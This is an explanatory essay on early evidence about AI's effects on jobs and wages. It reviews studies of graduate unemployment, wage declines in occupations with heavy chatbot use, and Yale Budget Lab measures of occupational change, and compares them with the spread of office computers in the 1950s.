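Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis for graduates in general. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI could still have lost out, because an average for all graduates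 can hide their losses and because those who take badly paid jobs are not counted as unemployed.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, suggests that AI could even widen inequality among those who keep their jobs. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use the chatbot Claude. In occupations where use was high, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of earners and 24.3 percent for service workers, while there was no significant effect for top earners. Losses that large in about two years would be extraordinary, and the figure for service workers probably rests on a handful of occupations, because few service jobs involve much use of a chatbot. Still, the larger losses among low earners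 are evidence against the hope that AI will hurt the best paid most.

Comparing professionals' pay with other workers' pay also leaves out owners. If AI lowers the pay of accountants and lawyers and their employers keep the savings, wages become more equal but total income becomes less equal.

### How fast are occupations changing?

The Budget Lab at Yale University has made the most direct comparison of AI's pace with that of earlier technologies. It tracks the percentage of workers in each occupation and compares how much this mix has changed since November 2022 with how much it changed after computers and the internet arrived. A simple version of such a measure adds up the sizes of the changes and halves the total. For example, if clerks fall from 20 to 17 percent of all workers and care workers rise from 10 to 13 percent, the result is 3 percent, which is the share of workers who would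 have to switch occupations to turn the old mix into the new one.

The Lab's 2025 report found that in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the occupational mix changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, by less than one percentage point according to ITPro's *AI isn't taking anyone's jobs, finds Yale study*. The researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the main cause. The percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising. In its update of 14 October 2026, the Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. EconoTimes reports that changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

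The Lab's comparison periods, which began in 1984 and 1996, were unusually calm. Deming and colleagues measured how much the shares of 20 broad groups of occupations changed in each decade since 1880. The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most volatile, as people left farms and railways for offices and professions. After 1970 the pace slowed for about thirty years. Change somewhat faster than in the Lab's comparison periods is therefore still slow compared with the decades when the first office computers arrived.

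The starting dates also mark different stages of adoption. A quarter of American workers already used a computer on the job in October 1984, while almost nobody had used ChatGPT in November 2022. Measuring both technologies from the same stage would be fairer, but would require deciding what level of use counts as the start.

A measure of the occupational mix can miss a good deal. If an accounting firm stops hiring trainees and its older staff stay longer, the proportion of accountants may hardly change. It also will not change if accountants keep their title while their tasks or pay change. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects more disruption within roles than between them, and an occupational count cannot detect changes within roles. Job losses spread evenly across all occupations would also leave the mix unchanged, though they would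 appear in the unemployment figures.

A sizeable job loss can look small in a measure of the occupational mix. Irwin and Brown report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend implies. That is 4 or 5 percent of white-collar jobs but only about 1 percent of all employment. If AI caused the whole shortfall, the occupational mix would shift by roughly one percentage point, about the same as the difference between the ChatGPT period and the earlier ones.

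The Lab's researchers acknowledge this weakness, comparing their method to an alarm that might miss a small stove fire but would certainly detect a burning house. Their result is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect.

The white-collar shortfall has other possible causes, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes research in which job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits AI.

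### What softened the change in the 1950s

Few people lost their jobs to office computers at first, partly because of the economy and the way companies were run, and partly because of what the machines could and couldn't do. A forecast based on the 1950s is reliable only where the same reasons still apply.

| | Large offices in the 1950s | Offices since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of similar work | Clerical jobs grew by about 15 percent in four years | White-collar jobs have fallen by about 2 percent since April 2023 |
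| People leaving | 15 percent of affected staff left or went on leave in 18 months | Young workers leave exposed jobs less often than before |
| Time to install | Nearly three years on average | Staff can start in a day, but reorganising takes much longer |
| Staff affected at first | About 5 percent of the office | People in almost any department |
| Work the machine can do | Tasks that someone has written down as rules | Also many tasks that people can't reduce to rules |

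Growth no longer protects office workers as it did. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 while the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs. People who can't get office work can still find jobs, but often of a different kind, whereas an insurance company's clerks in 1957 could usually find the same kind of work at another employer nearby.

Turnover is lower too, partly because hiring has fallen. People usually leave a job when they have found another, so fewer leave when many employers cut hiring at once. Suppose an office wants to shrink by 10 percent a year. If 15 percent of its staff leave each year, it can do this without layoffs and still hire some beginners. If only 7 percent leave, it must dismiss 3 percent or shrink more slowly, and it has no vacancies for beginners. In the 1950s, women also customarily gave up paid work when they married or had children, but that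 custom has largely disappeared.

Installation delays apply only partly to AI. Users don't have to wait 15 months for a chatbot, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers took up chatbots faster than any other new technology. Brookings lists obstacles that remain inside firms, such as privacy, security, legal liability and missing data, and these are greatest in law, finance and medicine. The need to reorganise work has delayed the adoption of other technologies for decades. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but Deming and colleagues report that only half of American factory capacity ran on electricity by the early 1920s, partly because owners had to redesign factories laid out around steam engines.

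Firms may need less time to redesign office work around AI, because software can also do some of the redesigning. According to Brookings, about half of the chats with Claude in 2025 helped someone with a task they were still doing, while businesses that built Claude into their own systems handed the task over completely in 77 percent of uses. This difference may be a sign of what will follow. Berger expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, through a long series of separate transitions, some of them rapid. Telephone exchanges changed in the same way, with automation taking decades to cross the country even though the operators in any one city lost their work in a few minutes.

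The limits of early computers are the least reliable part of this history as a guide to AI. A clerk whose payroll work went to the computer in 1957 could move to correspondence or customer complaints, because no computer could write a letter or answer a question. That limit lasted long enough for most of those clerks to finish their careers. AI can already do both tasks, and it is uncertain how long other work will stay beyond its reach. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs that are not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.
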